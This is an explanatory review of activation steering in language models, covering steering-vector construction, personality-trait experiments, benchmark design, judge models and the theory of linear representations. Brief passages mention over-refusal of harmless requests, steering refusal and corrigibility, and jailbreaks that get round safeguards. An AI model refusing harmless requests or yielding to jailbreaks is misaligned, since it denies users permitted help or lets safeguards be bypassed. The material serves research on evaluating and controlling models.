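# Can steering a language model's internals control its behaviour in general?

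## What it means to steer a model from the inside

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it writes. The model's weights, the values it learned in training, stay the same. An experimenter looks for a pattern in the computed numbers that goes with a behaviour, such as flattery or extraversion, and then strengthens or weakens that pattern. This works fairly well for some personality traits, which has raised hopes that the same method could also control a model's style, truthfulness, way of reasoning or readiness to refuse a request.

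### Activations, layers and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. A tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, typically a list of more than a thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through the network's layers in order, and each layer adds information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one using a sampling rule, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

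Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. They depend on context, so the word "bad" produces different activations in "not too bad actually" than in a complaint. Each layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own contribution to it. Most steering changes the residual stream. This vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so an experimenter can add another vector of that size at any point.

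The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations has an intelligible effect. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that distance along the direction encodes how strongly the concept is present. In older word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun judges the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are roughly directions, to be well supported, and the strong version, that all or nearly all are, to be almost certainly false for today's architecture. The weak version is enough for steering a single behaviour, provided that behaviour is one of those that roughly correspond to a direction, but a method meant to steer any behaviour needs much more than the weak version.

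### Building a steering vector

The term "activation engineering" comes from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which introduced a simple method of running the model on contrasting prompts, subtracting one set of activations from the other, and adding the resulting vector to the model's activations as it generates text. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues objected that a vector from a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs.

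Their contrastive pairs are multiple-choice questions. One question, meant to test corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it talk in more slang. The experimenter runs the question twice, once ending in the letter for "yes" and once in the letter for "no". Everything before that letter is identical, so the topic and wording of the question largely cancel when one subtracts. Averaging over many questions should then leave mostly the behaviour. With $a_L(p, c)$ for the activations at layer $L$ when prompt $p$ ends in answer $c$, and $N$ pairs, the steering vector is

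$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

While the model writes its answer, the experimenter replaces the residual stream $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value pushes towards the behaviour and a negative value pushes away from it.

A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers, the target were extraversion, and there were two contrastive pairs:

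| | Extraverted answer | Reserved answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Question 2 | (5, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (3, 1, 1) |

So $v$ = (3, 1, 1). If a new prompt produces $h$ = (2, 4, 1), a strength of 0.5 gives $h'$ = (3.5, 4.5, 1.5), and a strength of −0.5 gives (0.5, 3.5, 0.5).

The same toy case shows where side effects come from. If the second coordinate happened to encode formality, steering would also raise formality from 4 to 4.5. The value of a concept lying along (0, 1, −1) would not change at this layer, because that direction is at right angles to $v$. It is 4 − 1 = 3 before steering and 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 after. Braun calls directions that are not at right angles "entangled". Early word vectors had many entangled directions; in one well-known case, "programmer" minus "man" plus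 "woman" came out near "homemaker".

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still treats the difference in means as a widely used estimator and adds the scaled vector in the same way. But the formula gives a different vector for every layer and token position, so someone has to choose which one to use. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They also had to limit the vector's strength, because large values made the text worse. Some later methods use the input to determine whether to apply the vector (conditional steering) or how strongly to apply it (adaptive steering).

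### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting means asking for a behaviour in words. Fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its weights, so the new behaviour comes with every input. Steering changes the model's activations, leaving the weights and prompt alone, and an operator can turn it up, down or off between replies. It requires access to the activations, which outsiders have only for open models, but it takes little computing time. Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering can also add to the effect of a prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), 0.83 with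 steering and 0.93 with both. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the prompts might have closed some of the gap.

### Personality, where the wider claim starts

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of steering to character traits. According to *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), it targeted a few undesirable traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and "evil", and used a second language model to judge how strongly each answer expressed the trait. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) followed the extraction procedure on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral, paired each prompt with 20 questions, and took the difference in mean activations between the two sets at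 layer 15. On personality traits, the steered model averaged 90.8 out of 100 for expressing the trait, slightly above the 87.9 the same model averaged when prompted instead. But across all the behaviours they tried, coherence averaged only 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting.

Other groups have worked with the Big Five, the standard psychological model of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, suspected that a fixed middle layer was a poor choice, since models vary in depth and traits respond at different layers. They computed a difference in means at every layer from texts labelled high or low on a trait, combined these into one direction per trait, and then chose two layers at which to apply it. They picked one in advance by nudging each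 layer slightly on neutral prompts and finding where the next-token probabilities shifted most. They picked the other separately for each prompt, as the layer that reacted most to it. Steering at both, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, separated high from low traits better than either layer choice alone.

Bhandari and colleagues tested five models of 4 to 24 billion parameters and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, extraversion scored 2.7 without steering, 4.5 when steered up and 1.5 when steered down. The gap between the high and low scores averaged 2.64 points over the five traits and was smallest for openness, at 1.2. Steering didn't always work in both directions. On Qwen-14B, steering towards agreeableness lowered the score from 3.9 to 3.7. The researchers describe fluency as stable, which seems generous, since steering conscientiousness down on the Llama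 model reduced fluency from 4.7 to 3.4. Knowledge held up better. At a strength of 4, the lowest they used, accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 percentage points on MMLU (a broad exam-style benchmark) and by between −6 and +2 on the harder reasoning questions of ARC-Challenge. They compare their 2.64 with averages of 2.6 for prompting and 2.7 to 2.9 for two kinds of fine-tuning, but those figures come from another study that scored its models differently, so we can conclude little from the comparison.

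*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) properly compared steering with prompting. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had tried too narrow a range of steering strengths, so they measured strength in units of half the distance between the high-trait and low-trait averages and raised it step by step until the text stopped being fluent. Steering beat Personality Prompting, an established method of writing prompts for the Big Five traits, on 11 of 14 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by 3.6% to 16.4%. It lost on two Gemma models and failed outright on the smallest Gemma. Combining steering with the prompt beat either alone on 13 of the 14 models. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had found prompting stronger in 2025, using largely the same way of making vectors, which suggests that the search for the right strength matters a great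 deal.

The least encouraging result is on the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Frising and Balcells had it fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used regression to fit a direction to each trait. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements about itself the model picked from a list. In open-ended answers they saw little effect, and when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering made no difference. This may partly be because they added the vector only at the last token of the input. Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token the model generated and found weaker effects when they skipped tokens. Neither group tried the other's procedure, so the size of the model could also be the reason.

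### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Papers on steering often promise "fine-grained" control, and they mean quite different things by it.

Steering from the inside sometimes means intervening on only a small part of the network. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) change at most 100 individual coordinates of the activations. Others use directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts at a time. A small internal change can still have a large effect on behaviour, because later layers may use the same coordinate for several purposes.

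It can also mean that the target is more exact. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with three levels of target: a general quality, such as autonomy; a manner of showing it, such as talking about self-directed choices; and a specific piece of wording, such as the phrase "self-authored". Answers were scored from 0 to 4 on a combination of hitting the target, following the instruction and writing fluently. On the personality targets, with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mean-difference vector scored 3.10 at both the broadest and middle levels but only 0.05 at the most specific, about the same as the unsteered model's 0.06. A plain prompt scored 2.99, 3.21 and 3.17. A vector trained for the purpose scored 2.12 at the most specific level, so the failure there comes more from the mean-difference method than from steering itself.

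Steering strength can also be adjusted in small steps, and for personality traits this works well up to a point. Blas and colleagues raised the strength in ten even steps from zero to the best value they had found, for each trait and direction on 13 models. In 89% of these 130 runs, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the target trait. When Bas and Novak raised the strength past the best setting, trait expression fell again and coherence collapsed.

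Success in one of these senses is little evidence of success in the others. A vector that raises autonomy smoothly may still be useless for getting a particular phrase into the text. A prompt that produces the phrase every time doesn't provide a way to adjust the strength of its effect gradually.

### Three claims of generality

"Steering works in general" is also ambiguous. On the weakest reading, it means that one procedure can find a working vector for each new behaviour, though the experimenter may tune the procedure each time. Bas and Novak tested this by running a single extraction method on 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to deception. The method did well on personality traits and badly on impersonating people such as Marie Curie, so even the weakest claim needs to be limited to certain kinds of behaviour.

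A stronger claim is that steering has general settings, meaning that the same layer and strength work across behaviours without retuning. Panickssery and colleagues came close to this with Llama 2 13B Chat. They scaled their vectors to a common size and applied all seven at layer 13 with strengths of +1 and −1. On multiple-choice questions, six of the seven behaviours increased at +1 and decreased at −1. The exception was sycophancy, whose score fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they tried to increase it. Bas and Novak also used one layer for every behaviour, but the best strength differed between kinds of behaviour, and some formatting habits needed a much higher strength than the rest.

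The strongest claim is joint control, which means setting many behaviours at once without any of them disturbing the others, such as making a reply more extraverted, less neurotic and more formal but otherwise unchanged. In the toy case above, this requires perpendicular directions, and researchers disagree about whether personality traits have them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one group that successfully added vectors that were nearly perpendicular, and another that found the Big Five directions to depend on each other. Frising and Balcells got nearly perpendicular directions from their regression. Bhandari and colleagues, who used differences in means, found that three dimensions captured 93% to 96% of the variation among their five trait directions. Five perpendicular directions of equal length would leave at least a quarter of the variation outside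 any three dimensions, so theirs must overlap. The answer may depend partly on how researchers extract the directions.

The models' behaviour also suggests overlap. When Blas and colleagues steered one trait, the others tended to move with it. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.4 on Qwen3-8B and 0.7 on Gemma-3-12B. Correlation measures how regularly the other traits moved, not how far, and the target trait did move most. They did not add two vectors at the same time, but they did switch vectors partway through an essay on *Finding Nemo*, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from a gentle opening to a passage of sadism about Nemo's father and back to a story of friendship.

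## What evidence would show that one method controls many behaviours

An experiment can support one of the three claims of generality and leave the other two open, so each claim needs its own test.

### What would support or refute each claim

A researcher testing the claim that a steering procedure is general should first fix its details: how to write the contrastive pairs, which layers to search and how many strengths to try. The researcher should then run it on behaviours that played no part in its design. Success on nearly all of them supports the claim. Frequent failure refutes it for that procedure, though the claim may hold for other kinds of behaviour if the failures are mostly of one kind. The failure of one procedure doesn't show that steering can't work, since another may do better, as trained vectors did on the specific phrases that Xu and colleagues tested.

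To test whether settings are general, the researcher chooses a layer and strength on one group of behaviours, applies them unchanged to a second group, and compares the results with those from retuning for each behaviour in that group. A small gap supports the claim that the settings are general, and a large one refutes it. Two benchmarks that share a collection of 500 concepts handle strength differently. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, chose the best strength separately for every concept, so their scores are evidence only about the general procedure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used one strength per method throughout their tests on new languages and smaller training sets. This is closer to a test of general settings, but they had picked the strength using the same concepts and English prompts on which they then scored it, and they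 acknowledge that this may inflate the results.

Testing joint control requires applying several vectors together and measuring every behaviour, including those not targeted. Steering one behaviour at a time is a start, but it is already laborious, since ten behaviours allow 90 effects of one on another. Steering all ten together allows 1,024 combinations of "up" and "down". If no combination of strengths can set two behaviours independently, the claim of joint control fails for that pair. A side effect from a single vector is weaker evidence against the claim, because an operator may be able to cancel it with a second vector. For example, if raising extraversion also raises formality, a second vector might lower formality again, but tests would have to show that this works and has no harmful side effects.

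### An early set of criteria

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) blamed poor testing for much of the inconsistency in the evidence on steering. They argued that evaluations should use open-ended text, take account of the probabilities behind that text, allow comparison between behaviours, and include an informative baseline, such as the same model without steering.

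Their argument for testing on open-ended text uses the corrigibility vector of Panickssery and colleagues. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat with this vector and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when the question listed two answers to choose from. When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The vector would have passed a multiple-choice test, although it failed in the setting where people would use it.

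Word probabilities can show an effect of steering that the generated text misses. The same model, steered towards short-term thinking, completed a sentence about taking a car now or waiting a year for a better one. It wrote that it would wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But it had given "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, so another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

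Pres and colleagues then built a test around these criteria. For each open-ended prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite, and the researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. They focused on the cases where the unsteered model was least inclined towards the behaviour. On the hardest quarter, a method called Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts selected components of the network towards truthfulness, raised the rescaled log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by the same amount. The corrigibility vector lowered the score of opposing continuations by 0.04, but it also lowered that of corrigible ones by 0.01. The vector for short-term thinking lowered both scores. Measuring the two likelihoods separately therefore shows whether a vector promotes a behaviour or only suppresses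 its opposite.

The test only partly meets its first criterion, because the model scores prepared text instead of writing its own. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's continuations may differ from what Llama 2 would write. They also tested only one model.

### Choosing the behaviours

A claim that a method controls many behaviours means little unless it defines the population the behaviours were chosen from. Researchers often know from experience which behaviours are easy to steer, so a list they pick by hand can be full of easy cases even if they don't mean to mislead. Sampling at random from a defined population prevents this. It also lets researchers calculate how strongly success on every sampled behaviour supports a claim about the whole population.

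Suppose a researcher draws 50 behaviours at random and steering works on all 50. If the true failure rate in the population is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{50}$. It falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

At 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 6% is still possible. A sample of five behaviours, the same number as the Big Five traits, would allow a failure rate of up to 45% even if all five succeeded. To bring the limit below 1%, the researcher would need 299 successes in a row. The calculation assumes that every behaviour in the population had the same chance of selection, so it gives no limit for a hand-picked list, however long. The researcher also needs to define failure before looking at the results.

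Even a proper sample represents only the population it was drawn from. Wu and colleagues drew their 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and their larger collection includes entries such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". They note that such lists lean towards concepts tied to particular words and miss more abstract ones. If a method succeeded on all 500, we would know it was good at making models bring up topics, but we would still know little about whether it could make them more honest. Xu and colleagues used 72 concepts covering personality, sentiment and language features, but a language model generated them to fit the researchers' scheme, so they are not a random sample of behaviours either.

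Researchers should hold out some of the behaviours for testing until the method is final. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the method until it does well on the test, and the score won't carry over to new behaviours. In one demanding test of this kind, Wu and colleagues trained a model to turn a written description into a steering vector, and excluded the 500 test concepts from its training. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, these vectors scored 0.47 out of 2, compared with 0.63 for vectors trained on examples of each concept.

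The wording of a test question can also elicit the behaviour being tested. For example, a question about making one's own decisions invites talk of autonomy whether or not anyone steers the model. Xu and colleagues rewrote their questions to point towards a related but different concept, which reduces the risk of crediting a method with the effect of a question's wording.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

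A method that gets more attempts is more likely to score well by luck. If 14 strengths worked equally well and their measured scores differed only by independent random noise, the best-scoring one would look about 1.7 standard deviations better than it really was. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by using five of each concept's ten instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other five to score it.

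This removes the luck, but steering still got more attempts than prompting. Prompting has no strength to tune, so each concept got one prompt, written by another language model. The extra attempts may have helped steering, but prompting still won, so the imbalance makes the result more convincing.

A method can also do badly in a comparison because its inputs are poor. In the same benchmark, sparse autoencoder features did worse than mean-difference vectors, which Wu and colleagues attributed at least partly to the automatically generated labels for the features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same scoring but checks the labels by steering with the features, reports that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

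Every comparison should include prompting and fine-tuning, because otherwise steering gets credit for changes an operator could have got by asking the model. A control vector with no information about the target behaviour is also useful. Yang and colleagues made one by shuffling the training labels before taking the difference in means. If this vector changes the behaviour as much as the real one does, the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from anything the method learned about the target.

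The choice of strength matters just as much when comparing methods. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength made answers less relevant to the instruction for every steering method they tested. A researcher can therefore make almost any method look powerful by raising its strength, or harmless by lowering it. Yang and colleagues tested most adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plotted how strongly the target was expressed against the side effects. One method clearly beats another if it produces more of the target without more side effects.

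Testing a range of strengths also reveals effects that testing only one could miss. At low strength, some vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement probably came from a connection between the vector's concept and the exam questions rather than from small disturbances in general.

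A result on one model may not hold for models of a different size or training. The best steering method that Wu and colleagues tested came fairly close to prompting on Gemma-2-2B but fell far behind on Gemma-2-9B, mainly because the larger model was much better at following prompts. Their study and that of Yang and colleagues tested only these two Gemma models. Xu and colleagues tested models from three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), as did Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) in *SteeringSafety*, but no model in either study had more than 9 billion parameters.

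### Measuring success and side effects

The usual score for a steered answer combines three ratings: how well it expresses the concept ($C$), how well it responds to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The combination is their harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

with $H = 0$ if any rating is zero. On the 0-to-4 scale that Xu and colleagues use, an answer with ratings of 4, 4 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3, but a harmonic mean of 3/(0.25 + 0.25 + 1) = 2. A method therefore can't make up for garbled text by cramming in more of the concept.

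Yang and colleagues correctly calculate the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging, because averaging the ratings first can give a decent score to a method that fails on every answer. Suppose that, on a 0-to-2 scale, half of a method's answers express the concept perfectly but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), while the other half follow the instruction but leave out the concept (0, 2, 2). Every answer has a harmonic mean of zero, but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

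A fluent, relevant answer can be wrong and still have a high harmonic mean. The standard instructions for the second rating tell the judge to consider only whether the answer is on topic, so it can get full marks despite its errors. The three ratings also don't measure variety. A vector for "animals" could make a model write about cats every time and still score well, so *MAxBench* (2026) adds a diversity score.

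These ratings cover only the steered answers. To find side effects elsewhere, Siu and colleagues test the model on datasets that the steering did not target, covering matters such as bias, flattery, reasoning and political views. They define entanglement as the root mean square change over these datasets. With $D$ for the set of untargeted datasets and $y_d$ for the model's score on dataset $d$,

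$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

If steering changes the result on one of four datasets by 20 percentage points and leaves the other three unchanged, the average change is 5 points but the entanglement is 10, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. That suits the claim of joint control, under which any change the operator didn't ask for is a failure. But random variation between runs then adds to the entanglement too, so the fairest comparison is with the entanglement between two runs of the unsteered model.

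Yang and colleagues instead average the losses on eleven measures, counting gains as negative losses. A gain of 10 points on one dataset and a loss of 10 on another would cancel out in this average, but would give an entanglement of 10 under the other method. The average measures net harm better, but it can make a model that has changed a lot look unchanged.

Neither measure separates a loss of general ability from damage to behaviour close to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, make this separation with three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which steering changes only what it should. For each they compare a score $m$ on the steered model $M'$ and the original model $M$:

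$$\Delta = m(M') - m(M)$$

One example is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. Steering is supposed to reduce this.

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive. They test fluency, general knowledge and school mathematics.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. The model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
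- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives under pressure. The model should still refuse a harmful request when it comes with a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get round the model's safeguards.

A change for the worse is a negative $\Delta$ for exam accuracy but a positive $\Delta$ for the rate of compliance with harmful requests.

Steering largely passed Goyal and Daumé's first two tests but failed the third, so a researcher who checked only exam scores would have missed the damage. Most researchers have checked no further than that. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé list, eight came with some test of general specificity, two with at least a partial test of control specificity, and none with a test of robust specificity. They also object that *AxBench* prompts call for the concept even where it makes no sense in the answer,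 so the intended effect of steering can't be clearly separated from its side effects.

### How far to trust a model as judge

People can't read hundreds of thousands of steered answers, so researchers have another language model rate them. The main evidence that this works is a small study by Wu and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues describe. Five people each rated 30 steered answers from Gemma-2-9B. The judge model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with each other's at 0.57.

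The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high. A correlation of 0.58 means that the two sets of ratings share about a third of their variation. The correlation would also be the same if the judge scored every answer half a point too high, so it can't rule out a constant bias. The study covered six methods, but Yang and colleagues relied on it when comparing 23, including several that didn't exist when the five people did their rating.

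When a judge gives several ratings in one reply, the first may influence the rest. For example, an elegant answer may also get too high a rating for relevance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes calling the judge separately for each rating as a precaution.

Preventing a method from benefiting from the judge's quirks is harder. Wu and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the training examples, choose the best steering strength and give the final score. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to writing in its own style, methods that learn from its examples will have an advantage. Testing on new instructions won't remove that advantage, because the judge is still the same. Yang and colleagues used a different model to write the examples, but still used GPT-4o-mini to choose the strength and give the final score.

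Other groups use different judges and scales, so a score of 1.5 in one paper can't be compared with a 1.5 in another. Some targets don't need a judge, because a program can check whether a phrase appears or whether an exam answer is correct. Yang and colleagues use such checks where they can. No program can reliably recognise agreeableness or flattery, so for traits like these, researchers need people to rate a sample of answers for each kind of behaviour and each new method.

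## What the mathematics of steering allows and rules out

The hope that one steering procedure can control any behaviour rests on three premises: each behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, contrasting examples reveal that direction, and moving the activations along it changes the behaviour. We can work out mathematically what follows if a particular model satisfies these premises, though not whether it does. The consequences include some limits that no tuning will remove.

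### Behaviours as directions

The first premise is the linear representation hypothesis, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write as a sum. A feature is anything about a text that one can put a number on, such as how positive it is or whether it concerns dogs. If a text's features have the values $z_1, \dots, z_m$, its activations are

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i$$

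where $a_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. If this is right, steering has a simple meaning. The vector $h + \alpha a_i$ is exactly what the model would have computed for a text in which feature $i$ was higher by $\alpha$ and everything else was the same.

A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and language presumably involves many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference. Suppose no text has more than $k$ active features and a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) must recover each feature's value to within a fixed error. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed to store $m$ features then grows no faster than $k^2 \log m$. For a fixed $k$, the number of features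 a model can store therefore grows exponentially with its dimensions, but doubling $k$ takes roughly four times as many dimensions. The proof leaves out constants, so it doesn't give a figure for any real model, but a behaviour is unlikely to lack a direction because the model has run out of room.

Some theoretical work also addresses why training would produce such directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model of language, learning to predict the next token gives concepts linear representations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them, so linearity would not be an accident of one training run. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues,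 2026) lists experimental studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and political leaning, among others. It also points out that the main proofs apply only to a model's last layer, whereas probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

Some features clearly don't fit a single direction. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and several models represent numbers as a spiral when they add. Suppose an operator wanted a vector that moved every mention of a day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a very different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps round the circle add up to zero. The difference in means over all seven pairs is therefore also zero, so the usual method produces a vector that changes nothing. *The Linear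 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that a circular feature is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. A method that changed two coordinates together could steer it, but adding one vector can't. This may not be much of a problem for personality traits, which are matters of degree.

A feature may also have no linear representation that anyone can find. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations that appear often in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. If behaviours follow the same pattern, a general steering procedure should fail most often on those that are rare in the training data.

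Sometimes a search for a direction fails because of how the experimenter describes the feature. Probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello could tell black pieces from white only 62% to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead used probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A behaviour that looks impossible to steer might likewise have a direction under another description, but this possibility also makes it hard to show that any behaviour lacks one. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, because one can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of them. They propose that each claim should name its model, layer, feature and data. By that standard, finding a direction for honesty in one model is not evidence that the model has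 a direction for politeness, or that another model has one for honesty.

### Finding the direction from examples

Even if the first premise holds, a difference in means recovers the right direction only when the examples are well matched. Putting the sum above into the formula for a steering vector gives

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\right) a_i$$

where $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the average values of feature $i$ in the examples that show the behaviour and in those that don't. The vector contains the target, but also every other feature whose average differs between the two sets. If the extraverted answers are also longer and more cheerful, steering with $v$ will push towards length and cheer. Adding more examples of the same kind won't help, since the imbalance stays.

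There may also be no single correct steering direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that adding a small vector $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the model's output scores by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each score to each activation. If some nonzero vector $n$ has no effect on the scores, so that $Jn = 0$, then adding any multiple of $n$ to $v$ gives the same result in this approximation. Infinitely many vectors therefore steer equally well, and the success of one doesn't show that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour.

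The proof is less conclusive than it looks, because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on the next. As evidence for a large inert space, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But that figure comes from 200 prompts, which can't reveal more than 199 directions at one activation vector each, and it measures where activations vary, not what later layers ignore. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore.

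In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text for five traits, including formality and agreeableness. The scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations on the Llama model and 0.13 on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which counts as negligible. But on Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as steering had, so the outputs did change in ways the classifiers didn't detect. Venkatesh and Kurapath find it reassuring that adding this vector changed the next-token scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length, by a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 on Qwen. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one is a step $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding one, so a model that responded equally to every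 direction would give a ratio of about 0.71.

A weaker version of their conclusion does not require an inert space. Suppose there is a single vector $w$ such that $w \cdot h$ measures how inclined the model is towards the behaviour. Then every $v$ with the same value of $w \cdot v$ has the same effect on that behaviour. This condition constrains one dimension of $v$ and leaves the other 4,095 free, so the many vectors that satisfy it differ in their side effects. That makes it harder to read a concept's meaning off a vector, but it helps an operator, who can look among these vectors for the one that does least harm.

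Additional assumptions can restore uniqueness. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers a dictionary of features that describes every activation exactly and uses only a few features for each text. If the texts include every combination of features, any other equally efficient dictionary is either the same one or uses at least twice as many features for some text. This supports the idea behind sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't show that any particular training method finds the right dictionary, and a difference in means doesn't use sparsity.

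How strongly the positive and negative examples separate in activation space may not predict which vectors will work. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Bas and Novak found no meaningful relationship between this separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours. One possible reason, based on the formula for $v$, is that features that merely accompany the behaviour in the examples increase the separation as much as the behaviour itself does. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the contrary hypothesis that steering success depends on separation.

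### Moving along the direction

Another possible reason is that a model can hold information without acting on it. Lee and colleagues stress that a probe can show that the activations contain information about a behaviour without showing that later layers use it. Yao and colleagues add that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. Halving the size of a coordinate's units would double its entry in a steering vector but halve its entry in a probe. An experimenter who adds a probe's weights to the activations assumes that the probe and the steering vector point the same way.

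When steering works, it does so only over a limited range of strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analysed a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of words. As the strength increases, the total probability of the target concept's words follows an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most of these words rise and then fall as a few words come to dominate. The researchers then steered eleven real models, with up to several billion parameters, towards twelve concepts such as joy and evil. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation displaced the concept's words.

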